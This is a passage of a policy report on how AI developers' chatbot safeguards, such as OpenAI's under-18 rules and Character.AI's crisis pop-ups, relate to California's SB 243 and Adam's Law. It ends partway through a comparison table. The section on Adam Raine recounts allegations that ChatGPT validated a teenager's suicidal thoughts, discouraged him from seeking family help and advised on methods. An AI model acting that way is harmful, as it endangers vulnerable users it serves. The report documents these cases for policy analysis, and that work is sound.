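# How AI developers' choices about chatbot behaviour become rules for their competitors

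## How one developer's choice can become a rule for all

Companies that develop AI chatbots decide how their own products behave, including which requests they decline, how they treat teenagers and what they claim about themselves. A similar requirement sometimes appears later in a law, a code of practice or a government's purchasing terms, and then applies to competitors too. Rules against chatbot romance with minors are a recent example. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the rules for users under 18 "prohibit romantic engagement", as the company's policy chief O’Leary wrote in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026). In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027 it requires every operator that admits minors to take reasonable measures to keep its companion chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic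 interest in them. California law defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state, and a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations, with listed exceptions.

OpenAI's rule came before California's and resembles it, but that does not show that California took its rule from OpenAI. Legislators, parents and psychologists had their own reasons to want such a rule. OpenAI's practice may have supplied the regulatory baseline (the least that a rule requires of every company it covers), or OpenAI and California may have arrived at similar rules independently.

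### What a developer can change alone

AI character is the broadest term in this subject. In *The importance of AI character*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define it as the stable behavioural dispositions of an AI system. The system includes the trained model and what surrounds it, such as the system prompt and the filters that block some outputs. By this definition, an AI doesn't need a human-like personality to have a character, and even one that rigidly follows fixed rules has one.

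A model specification is a developer's written description of how its model is meant to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and its competitor Anthropic's is called Claude's Constitution. Most of the *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model, but OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends the document mainly for human readers, including policymakers. Each policy in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Users cannot override hard rules, such as the rule against helping to build a bomb, but they can change defaults. For example, the model is normally not abusive, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one. OpenAI places its safeguards for under-18s alongside the hard rules, so a teenager cannot switch them off by asking.

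A developer's refusal policy sets out which requests its model should decline. Drawing that line can be difficult even when everyone agrees about the harm. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI described a security company that wants fake phishing emails to train software that catches real ones, but a scammer could use the same emails.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before a conversation with the user begins. The developer can write one, and so can a business that builds a product on the developer's model. A tutoring company, for instance, might tell the model to keep to schoolwork.

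A developer can loosen its specification, refusal policy and system prompts as easily as it can tighten them, without asking anyone. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Meta's internal content standards once permitted romantic interactions with children, and Meta deleted those lines after public criticism, without a legislature having to act.

Character is harder to change, because a developer has to train it into the model and the training may not work. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training lags behind new text, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every situation that users create. The company aims to keep the document about zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. So a legislature that copies a sentence from a model specification is writing into law a target that the developer itself may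 sometimes miss. The duty to take "reasonable measures" in Adam's Law allows for that gap, whereas a flat ban on the output would not.

The law may also apply to a different company from the one that trained the model. California imposes its duties on operators. An operator that licenses another company's model can write a system prompt and add filters, but it depends on the developer for the rest.

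### The argument about competition

Whether one developer's choices matter beyond its own customers depends on how competition affects them. MacAskill and Davidson believe that AI character will have large effects on society, because AI systems will advise leaders, draft legislation and run organisations. The most serious objection, in their view, is that competitive pressure will undo whatever a developer decides today.

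The objection is that a developer's choices make only a marginal difference to what happens, for two reasons. The first is competition. If customers prefer an assistant that helps with everything, or one that flatters them, a developer with a stricter product loses business until it relents. Competition could also push towards customisation. If models that anyone can download and retrain come close to the best ones, users will choose their models' characters and no developer's preference will count for much. The second reason is that a determined user will ignore the model's advice against a task, or break the task into innocent-looking pieces.

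MacAskill and Davidson concede much of this but argue that competition still leaves developers some freedom. Companies with very different cultures survive side by side, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. They add that some changes would barely reduce sales, particularly those that govern rare events. Constitutional crises, for example, are too infrequent for market pressure to shape how models respond to them.

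One of their replies is about path-dependence. The public does not yet have firm expectations of AI, they write, and the AI systems people have already met will shape them. If people grow used to assistants with ethical commitments, they will be horrified by one that helps with something unethical, and companies will build to suit them. If people instead grow used to assistants that act as pure instruments, help with anything legal will seem natural, and companies will build for that. Either outcome could be stable. Public opinion in turn affects regulation, which they judge to be even more clearly path-dependent.

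If they are right, the objection is wrong to treat competitive pressure as a fixed outside force, because part of that pressure consists of customers' expectations and legal duties that earlier developers helped to create. For example, a company that would profit from a romantic chatbot for fourteen-year-olds faces a different market once the law prohibits such chatbots.

The argument needs several things to be true, and the essay supports some of them better than others.

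A developer's choice can have shaped a law only if the law could have turned out differently. MacAskill and Davidson observe that the public cares intensely about some matters, such as child sexual abuse material, and hardly at all about others, such as what an AI thinks about the foundations of ethics. Chatbots that court children are close to the first kind. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, both companies announced new protections for teenagers under the same wave of criticism, so companies were moving in one direction before Adam's Law existed. The law is weak evidence that early product choices steer regulation, because public opinion had already pushed companies towards the same position. Stronger evidence would come from a subject on which the public had no settled view and developers had made different choices.

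The developer's choice must also have helped to cause the rule. The essay argues this by analogy, noting that attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition all changed greatly. These histories make it plausible that opinion about a technology can change, but they do not show a company's design decision leading to a statute by changing public opinion, and the essay cites no case where this happened.

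The expectations then have to become hard to change. The argument relies on opinion being easy to change now, so that today's products can shape it, and harder to change later, so that their influence lasts. If opinion stays easy to change, the next scandal or popular product can undo the influence of the first products.

Finally, the rule must apply to companies that would have chosen differently, and it must change what they sell. A rule that exempts those companies, or that nobody enforces, does not change competition.

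A developer can also bypass the public and propose its practice directly to lawmakers. In November 2025 OpenAI published a framework for teenagers' use of AI and offered it as "a practical starting point for policymakers" (*Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint*, 2025). If a legislature adopts such a proposal, MacAskill and Davidson would be right that early choices shape regulation. But the influence would have come through a company's policy office rather than the habits of millions of users, so it would tell us little about whether products shape public expectations. I expect this route to be the more common of the two, since legislators can read a company's proposal quickly.

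Governments can also influence developers. MacAskill and Davidson expect governments to make demands about AI behaviour, haphazardly, once the systems are powerful enough to worry them. They propose that developers work out in advance which AI characters a broad coalition of powerful parties would accept, an approach they call compromise alignment. A specification written that way would include the state's wishes before the state made any rule, so it would be hard to tell whether the state had copied the developer or the developer had copied the state.

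Some critics focus on competition, but Michael Dickens raised a different objection. In a comment on the forum version of the essay *AI character is a big deal* (2026), he argued that present-day work on character has little to do with controlling a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that little besides that control matters for the long-term future. Davidson replied that the years before such a system will shape the institutions around it and who controls it. Evidence about chatbot laws may be relevant to the narrower claim about competition, but it cannot settle this disagreement.

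### Four routes from practice to rule

A developer's practice can become binding on others in four ways. These differ in who writes the rule and how easily a company can avoid being bound by it.

- A statute binds every company that fits its definitions, whether or not the company agrees. Legislators write it, and developers influence it from outside, by lobbying or by example.
- A code of practice binds the companies that sign it. The European Union's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models works this way: signing is a means of showing compliance with the EU AI Act, and a company that declines must show compliance by other means.
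- A purchasing condition binds companies that want to sell to a particular government. A developer can avoid it by giving up the sale. Other customers feel the effect only if the developer ships them the same model.
- An industry code can become binding when a regulator registers it, as happens in Australia. Companies or their trade bodies draft the text, and it then covers firms that had no part in the drafting. Developers have the most direct hand in the wording here.

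Rules also differ in what they require. Some forbid the chatbot to do a certain thing or require the company to try to prevent it. Others require only that a company disclose the behaviour it intends. Adam's Law includes both kinds. Its provision on romantic interest governs what the chatbot does, while another provision requires operators that admit minors to publish a child safety policy, with a high-level description of how they designed the chatbot to prevent harm.

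The difference matters for the argument about competition because a rule about behaviour removes an option from every company it covers. A disclosure rule can require all companies to publish a specification, as one developer already does by choice, but it leaves them free to decide the contents. Two companies could publish opposite policies on flattery and both comply. Such a rule narrows the range of AI characters only indirectly, if the published text exposes a company to embarrassment or gives a regulator something to hold it to.

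### Telling influence from coincidence

Four checks help to separate a rule that came from a developer's practice from one that merely resembles it.

Dates are the easiest to establish. If the rule came before the practice, the developer cannot have inspired it. The reverse order proves much less, because a company may adopt a practice when it sees a law coming, which makes the practice partly a product of that law. Axios reported in *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) that when OpenAI released its blueprint, several states were considering AI safety laws and senators had introduced a bill to ban chatbots for minors. It also noted that stricter European requirements might soon apply, which gave such companies a reason to build protections early. The order can also depend on which date one counts. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*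 (2025) that it had added principles for under-18s to the Model Spec that December, but two months earlier, in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it had described a version of ChatGPT for minors with less romantic roleplay.

The next check is how closely the wording matches. Two texts that both forbid romance with children may share only a subject, but if they also share an unusual phrase, an arbitrary number or a list in the same order, coincidence is much less likely. Copyright would not stop a drafter from copying at least one version of OpenAI's specification, which the company put into the public domain, as *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains. Different wording does not rule out influence, though, because legislative drafters put ideas into their own statutory language.

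Documented contact between a company and a rule-maker is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between the company's practice and the rule. Such contact may be a letter, testimony, a joint proposal or an official's acknowledgement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, states that the bill was intended to build on a ballot measure from OpenAI and the campaign group Common Sense Media. This links OpenAI to the text but does not show whose idea each clause was. A company may also endorse a rule that was coming anyway, perhaps because compliance will cost its rivals more.

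A claim that a developer influenced a rule is most often weakened by finding another source that explains the rule equally well, such as an earlier bill, a campaign group, a lawsuit or a clinical guideline. The same analysis mentions a 2025 bill, which the governor vetoed, that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of sexually explicit interactions with them. At the time of OpenAI's blueprint, Axios reported litigation over a teenager's suicide, and such a case puts pressure on both the company and the legislature. According to OpenAI, the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the under-18 principles. If psychologists' advice reached both the developer and the lawmakers, the two texts could agree without either having borrowed from the other.

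## California's 2025 companion chatbot law

Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), a California law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. Several of its duties resemble safeguards that Character.AI, a platform where people chat with AI versions of fictional characters, had announced more than a year earlier. The company's safeguards included a pop-up directing suicidal users to a crisis line, a notice after long sessions and a reminder that the characters are not real. A teenager's death and his mother's lawsuit had prompted both the company and the legislature to act, so the law may not have been based on the company's safeguards, even though they came first.

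### What SB 243 requires

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by what the product can do, so a company cannot avoid the law by marketing its chatbot as an assistant. The law leaves out three groups of products:

- bots that serve only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help
- video-game bots that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
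- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotion in the user

ChatGPT has many uses besides productivity, so the law appears to cover it. A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet called the definition vague and asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews meets a "social need". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its July analysis of the bill, *Companion chatbots* (2025), that social needs mean the kind of belonging people find with friends, partners and family. The committee wanted general-purpose chatbots included because some users had already formed intense attachments to them.

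Two disclosure duties apply whatever the user's age. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, the operator must give clear notice that it is artificial. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

An operator may let its chatbot engage with users only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. The law does not list the phrases that should trigger a referral or set a required detection rate.

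Further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor:

- It must tell the minor that they are talking to an AI.
- At least every three hours of continuing conversation, it must by default remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct, or from directly telling the minor to engage in such conduct.

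On this wording, written sexual role-play with a minor seems to fall outside the third duty if the chatbot produces no images and gives no direct encouragement. The law does not require an operator to find out who is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) pointed out that what an operator "knows" may depend on the information it collects and on a separate California law about age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor).

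From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of California's public health department. They must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, without including personal information. The office publishes the data. Operators must measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods", which the law does not define.

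Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation may sue. A court can order the operator to comply, award legal fees and award damages equal to the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each missed reminder as a separate violation, an injured user with a smaller provable loss would receive $20,000 for twenty of them. TechNet's coalition objected that a mere glitch could expose a company to such claims, and it wanted only the state's Attorney General to enforce the law.

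### Lawsuits, product changes and bill versions

The company's announcements and the bill's versions overlap in time:

- 28 February 2024: Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.
- 23 October 2024: Common Sense Media (2024) responded to news of a lawsuit against Character.AI over his death. The same day the company publicised new safeguards, including the crisis pop-up, as TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reported. The Decoder listed two more, a warning in every chat that the AI is not real and a notice after an hour-long session.
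- 12 December 2024: Days after parents filed another lawsuit, over a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old, Character.AI described a separate model for teenagers that would steer away from sensitive or suggestive content. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) added that the company wanted, "eventually", to stop teenagers from dismissing the hour-long notice.
- January 2025: State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243, according to Bellan (2025), in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots*.
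- 28 March 2025: An amended version covered users of all ages. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) set out, it included a crisis protocol, a three-hourly reminder and a right to sue.
- 31 March 2025: THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) covered optional activity reports for parents, which teenagers could turn on or off.
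- May 2025: New York's governor signed a companion chatbot law as part of the state budget.
- August 2025: After reports that ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged the suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature to press for safeguards.
- 4 September 2025: Amendments removed much of SB 243 and added its present duties towards minors.
- 10 and 11 September 2025: The bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3.
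- 13 October 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064.
- 29 October 2025: Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, a step that Fortune (2025) called a dramatic change of policy. The ban applied from 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

Some of Character.AI's safeguards were older than the announcements. Harrison Dupré reported in *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* that the company's terms of service had prohibited the promotion of suicide since at least October 2023. In late 2024, the company replaced its old disclaimer, "everything characters say is made up", with more detailed text, according to *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.

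The announced crisis referral pop-up proved unreliable in a small test by journalists who were looking for failures. Shortly after the October announcement, Harrison Dupré's team held 16 conversations with characters that offered support to people in mental distress. The pop-up appeared three times, in response to only two phrases. Many other explicit statements of suicidal intent did not trigger it, and when it did appear, the testers could ignore it and continue the conversation. After the journalists contacted the company, more phrases began to trigger the pop-up.

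General-purpose chatbots had crisis referrals too. In July 2025 the Assembly committee wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already ran systems to detect suicidal ideation and routinely directed users to help. The existence of OpenAI's system did not show how well it worked, and the allegations about Adam Raine became public the following month. The committee described features of Replika, another companion app, such as paid relationship types including partner or spouse, but mentioned no crisis safeguards. Its evidence of existing practice therefore came from the large developers, although the bill was named after companion products.

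### What the September amendments removed

The early versions differed considerably from the law. The digest of the first version in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) describes a bill that covered only minors, banned certain rewards, and required an annual report and audits. It mentions neither a crisis protocol nor a right to sue. Amendments that spring added both and extended the bill to adults. The audits and the ban on rewards remained in the bill until September.

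| Subject | Version of 3 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No provision |
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For everyone only where a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors always, with a reminder every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Respond to suicidal thoughts that users express | Also prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content |
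| Audits | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | No provision |
| Annual count | Users' expressions of suicidal ideation, and times the chatbot raised the subject | Crisis referrals |
| Excluded products | Customer-service bots | Also some business tools, video-game bots and voice assistants |
| Sexual content and minors | No provision | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement |

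The rewards provision dealt most directly with how companion products hold attention. It covered rewards given at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, a technique that the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics said other digital products had long used to increase engagement. The Assembly committee gave the example of a chatbot that sends an inactive user an unsolicited "I miss you". The provision also applied to anything that encouraged more frequent or longer use, so it could have covered many ordinary design choices.

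The change to the annual count is less noticeable but affects what the public can learn. The July version would have required operators to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, a direct measure of failure. Under the enacted law, they count referrals, which an operator makes only when its detection works. A low count could therefore mean that few users were in distress, or that the system missed most of the suicidal messages it received, as Character.AI's did in Harrison Dupré's test.

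Some amendments strengthened the bill. The crisis protocol now has to deal with what the chatbot produces as well as what the user types, and the duty on sexual content is new. The campaign group Tech Oversight California thought these gains were too small. In *SB 243 Remove Support*, a letter of 7 September (Haworth, 2025), its director called the protection against sexual content "the lowest possible bar" and objected to the exemptions, the loss of audits and the wait until July 2027 for reports. She also expected operators to ignore their users' ages, since the duties towards minors depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor.

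Common Sense Media, which had endorsed the bill in February, also withdrew its support, as did the California paediatricians and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The paediatricians feared that the bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were safe. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes these withdrawals, along with growing industry support for the bill. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had opposed the bill, came to support it. The head of the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, called it "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet still had concerns, and a coalition of AI start-ups asked Newsom to veto it.

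SB 243 appealed to industry partly because AB 1064 would have been more restrictive. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. A trade group that expected the governor to sign at least one of the bills had good reason to prefer SB 243, so its support is poor evidence that the bill placed no burden on its members. Safety groups had reason to prefer AB 1064, and they could drop the weakened SB 243 while the stronger bill was still before the governor. Other supporters stayed with SB 243, including the advocacy group Transparency Coalition and Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, who had testified for the bill at several hearings.

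Lima-Strong describes the cuts as concessions that trade groups secured. Two people briefed on the amendments also told him that the bill's authors had consulted the governor's office on them. Padilla defended the compromise by saying that protections need both a legislature to pass them and a governor to sign them.

The rewards ban was also vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued in the spring that a blanket ban would restrict speech to all users, including adults, and that courts would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. The Senate Judiciary Committee had discussed the same problem at length. Even a legislator with no sympathy for the companies might have dropped the ban to protect the rest of the bill.

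### Whether the surviving duties matched existing products

Much of what survived required no more than Character.AI had already announced, and some of it required less. The company was putting a reminder in every chat, whereas the law requires one for adults only where they might be misled. Character.AI planned to show its session notice after one hour, while the law requires one after three. The Assembly committee cited a figure of about two hours a day for the platform's average user, so even someone who did an average day's use in one sitting would finish before the legal reminder was due. Very heavy users, who may need the reminder most, would still receive it.

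The law's sexual content duty is also narrower than Character.AI's aim for its teenage model, which was to reduce "sensitive or suggestive" content in general. Meta's internal standards once permitted conversations with children that LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* described as "sensual", and these would not clearly breach SB 243 if they stayed in ordinary text.

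Of the law's requirements, the crisis referral most closely matches what companies already did, since Character.AI and the large developers all had one. But a company that offers referrals voluntarily can stop, and it need not disclose how it decides when to make one. SB 243 makes a protocol compulsory, requires the operator to publish it and gives injured users a claim in court. It also introduced an annual report to a state office.

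The legislature's main cuts to the bill included the three-hour reminder for all users, even though Character.AI had already announced a more frequent notice. TechNet's coalition had called the reminder unnecessary for general-purpose models, which it said posed less risk of deception than a realistic character. A reminder that suited a role-play app would have interrupted many more people using ChatGPT or Gemini for other things. This suggests that the objections of large general-purpose developers affected the final bill more than the practice of the leading companion company did.

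The legislature did not accept all of those objections. It kept the right to sue, which the same coalition had opposed and which is the main way to enforce the law against a company that ignores it. It also kept general-purpose chatbots within the law's definition, although the new exclusions removed some similar products. Many companies could meet the final bill's duties cheaply, but they could be sued if they did not.

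### Was Character.AI the source?

Character.AI's crisis pop-up came about three months before the bill, so it could have influenced the bill, but the dates fit a common cause, the Setzer case, at least as well. The company publicised its safeguards as news of the Setzer lawsuit broke, and Senator Steve Padilla held a press conference with Setzer's mother to call for the bill, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. A lawmaker who read the complaint would have thought of a crisis referral without knowing that the company had just added one.

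The law's wording shows little sign of borrowing from Character.AI. The company's pop-up named the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, while the law refers generally to crisis service providers. The company's session notice and the law's reminder are based on the same idea but use different intervals. The law's three-hour interval does match the one in New York's AI companion law, and two drafters are unlikely to choose the same arbitrary number independently. SB 243 contained the figure by 28 March 2025, and New York's governor signed her state's law in May, but New York's text must have existed in draft before then, so these dates do not show who wrote the number first.

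The best-documented contact between industry and the bill's authors concerns the amendments. Trade groups praised Padilla for working with them to tighten the bill's language. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, compared with just over $94,000 for Common Sense Media and $1,500 for Tech Oversight California. These totals cover other bills too. The committee analyses describe SB 243 as author-sponsored, meaning no outside organisation formally proposed it, and they do not credit Character.AI with any of the text.

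California law already required bots to be disclosed in some cases, so SB 243's drafters did not need Character.AI's disclaimer as a model for the notice that a chatbot is artificial. A 2018 statute prohibits people from using undisclosed bots to deceive others into buying something or to influence their vote. SB 243 extended the idea to emotional relationships.

Developers' existing practice also entered the debate over costs. When TechNet's coalition complained about the cost of reports and audits, the Assembly committee answered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected suicidal users and referred them to help, so they probably already tracked how often this happened. The committee was using these companies' voluntary practice to argue that every company could afford a reporting duty. The argument had limited success. A reporting duty survived, but with a weaker count and a delayed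 start. The audits, which the committee defended on other grounds, were dropped.

### Companion and chatbot laws in other states

Supporters and critics of SB 243 both expected other states to follow California. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, told Lima-Strong that when a law passes in California "it becomes the law of the United States". Tech Oversight and the paediatricians assumed the same when they warned that a weak law would set a bad precedent. The first state chatbot laws cannot confirm this expectation, because New York acted before California, and Maine and Utah took different approaches in their own 2025 laws. The comparisons below rely on the Future of Privacy Forum's account of these laws.

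New York's law is the most similar to SB 243, and Tech Policy Press described the California law as mirroring it. Both require a notice that the chatbot is artificial and some response to self-harm. New York requires the notice for all users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. SB 243 had the same rule until September, when California weakened it for adults.

The two laws also define companion chatbots differently. New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted. California's is slightly broader because it omits those features and instead covers chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. New York prohibits offering an AI companion without "reasonable efforts" to detect and address self-harm, while California requires a published protocol and annual figures, which give outsiders more to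 examine.

A second New York bill, which had not passed when the Forum compared them, would have required the notice at the start and every three hours. It would also have extended the safety duty to physical or financial harm to other people, which SB 243 does not address.

Maine's law covers chatbots more broadly, has no self-harm protocol, and requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure without specifying how often. SB 243 uses the same adjectives, but the Forum found them in every disclosure requirement it compared, so they are standard drafting language and weak evidence of copying. Utah requires disclosure before a user can access the chatbot's features, or when the user asks whether they are talking to an AI. California's requirement depends instead on what a reasonable person would believe.

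Six of the seven main chatbot bills that the Forum compared in 2025 required disclosure, but the bills generally did not require audits. California's legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 243, which made it more like the other states' laws. SB 243 still differed in its duties towards known minors, which the Forum considered the first of their kind in an enacted companion law, and in its right to sue for at least $1,000.

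At the end of the 2025 sessions, no state had banned companion chatbots for minors or adults. The Forum wondered whether legislatures in 2026 would keep to disclosure or start to restrict use, and noted that a new federal bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. California's legislature moved towards restriction in 2026, when it passed Adam's Law. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* names Padilla and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan among the law's authors. Bauer-Kahan had written the bill that Newsom vetoed in favour of SB 243.

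## California's Adam's Law and OpenAI's rules for teenagers

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of companion chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, he promised to work with the legislature on another bill the following year. He signed that bill, Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Between the veto and the signing, OpenAI wrote rules for how its models treat under-18s, backed a ballot measure on the same subject, launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and negotiated with the bill's authors. The company had several opportunities to influence the law, but it also had eleven months' warning that a law was coming.

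### Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the committee's summary of the allegations, the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help, advised him on methods and encouraged him to drink. His parents sued OpenAI and supported the bill, which Senator Padilla's office said was named after him.

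Several parts of the law correspond to those allegations. Operators must take measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or alcohol use, and from discouraging a child who wants to tell an adult about a safety concern. A drafter could have taken these requirements from the family's complaint without reading any developer's rules. OpenAI reacted to the same case, announcing after the lawsuit that parents would be able to link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and be notified if its system detected that the teenager was in acute distress.

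### What operators must do

The enacted text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it appears to cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT as well as role-play apps. It excludes chatbots that colleges provide only for education and those that employers provide only to their staff. Most of its duties apply to operators that allow users under 18.

Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law requires age assurance, unless an operator gives every user the protections meant for children. An operator can rely on the Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 California law under which parents can set a child's device to send apps an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or adult) without identifying the child. If that fails, the operator must use an age determination made under another state law.

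Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk that the chatbot will cause children physical, financial or psychological harm, invade their privacy or unlawfully discriminate against them. The operator must describe its tests and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found and record those steps.

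The crisis protocol must refer children to a service such as a suicide hotline. If the operator concludes that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would put the child at risk), give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. After a death or serious self-harm that the operator knows was based on the child's conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

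Four default settings apply to children, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones, with an exception for older teenagers.
- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

A teenager whose account has no linked parent cannot get these settings changed, even at 17. The daily limit covers only one operator's products, so a teenager who reaches it on ChatGPT could switch to a competitor's chatbot.

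The law also brings back independent audits, which the legislature had cut from SB 243. Every two years, and before any modification that raises the risk to children, an auditor must examine whether the operator has followed its own policies and the law. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032. The operator publishes a high-level summary and sends a fuller one to the Attorney General, who can obtain the whole report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

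The most that public prosecutors can seek for a violation is $5,000 per child if the company was negligent and $15,000 per child if it acted intentionally. A company that negligently failed in one duty towards 10,000 children could therefore face a penalty of up to $50 million. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the chatbot's conduct, but not over a missing audit or risk assessment. They must show actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

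### A six-month gap in 2027

The duties begin in stages:

- 1 January 2027: The law takes effect. The section on age assurance has no later starting date.
- 1 July 2027: Risk assessments, crisis protocols, default settings, conduct rules and limits on advertising and data begin.
- 1 January 2028: Operators must have tested their safety controls with children and parents, and the Attorney General must have opened a channel for complaints.
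- 1 January 2029: Operators of existing chatbots must have completed their first audit.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion has no delayed date, so it takes effect in January, as the National Law Review's dates for the Act imply, while the replacement duties start in July. For six months, neither law will require an operator to take measures against sexually explicit images or to remind a 14-year-old to take a break. The operator will have to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled.

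The gap is limited because SB 243 still requires a crisis protocol for users of every age and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Large companies are also unlikely to remove safeguards for teenagers for half a year and then rebuild them. The gap matters more for a small operator that added the three-hour reminder only because SB 243 required it.

This looks like a side effect of making the bill consistent with SB 243. TechNet had complained that the two set different rules for the same reminders and the same sexual content, and the committee suggested aligning them. The legislature did so by deleting the older duties, but it would have had to postpone the deletion until July to avoid the side effect.

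The deletion also has a lasting effect on lawsuits, because claims about the new reminders fall under Adam's Law. That law lacks SB 243's minimum award of $1,000 per violation and sets a higher threshold for emotional harm.

### Fourteen kinds of conduct

The part of the law closest to a model specification is a list of fourteen things a chatbot should not do with a child. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent each one. The list does not stop a chatbot from giving age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

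OpenAI announced its under-18 principles on 18 December 2025, almost nine months before Newsom signed the law. They apply to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI described four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and the use of trusted resources, to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. It also listed subjects that call for extra care, including self-harm, romantic or sexualised role-play, dangerous substances, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that the under-18 rules prohibited romantic engagement, encouragement of emotional dependence, and claims to be human or sentient.

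The table compares the law with these public descriptions. OpenAI's general Model Spec also applies to teenagers, so ChatGPT's behaviour may still be restricted where the entry is "none". The second column relies on the committee's summary of the bill as it stood on 25 June 2026.

| Conduct in the law | In the June bill? | Nearest under-18 rule or safeguard at OpenAI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or serious harm to others | Yes | Extra care with self-harm, substances and disordered eating (December 2025) | Close |
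| Trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device | Yes | None | None |
| Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child | Yes | Extra care with explicit content and sexualised role-play (December 2025) | Close |
| Depicting the child or someone else in such material, including deepfakes | Yes | Extra care with explicit content, but no mention of deepfakes | Partial |
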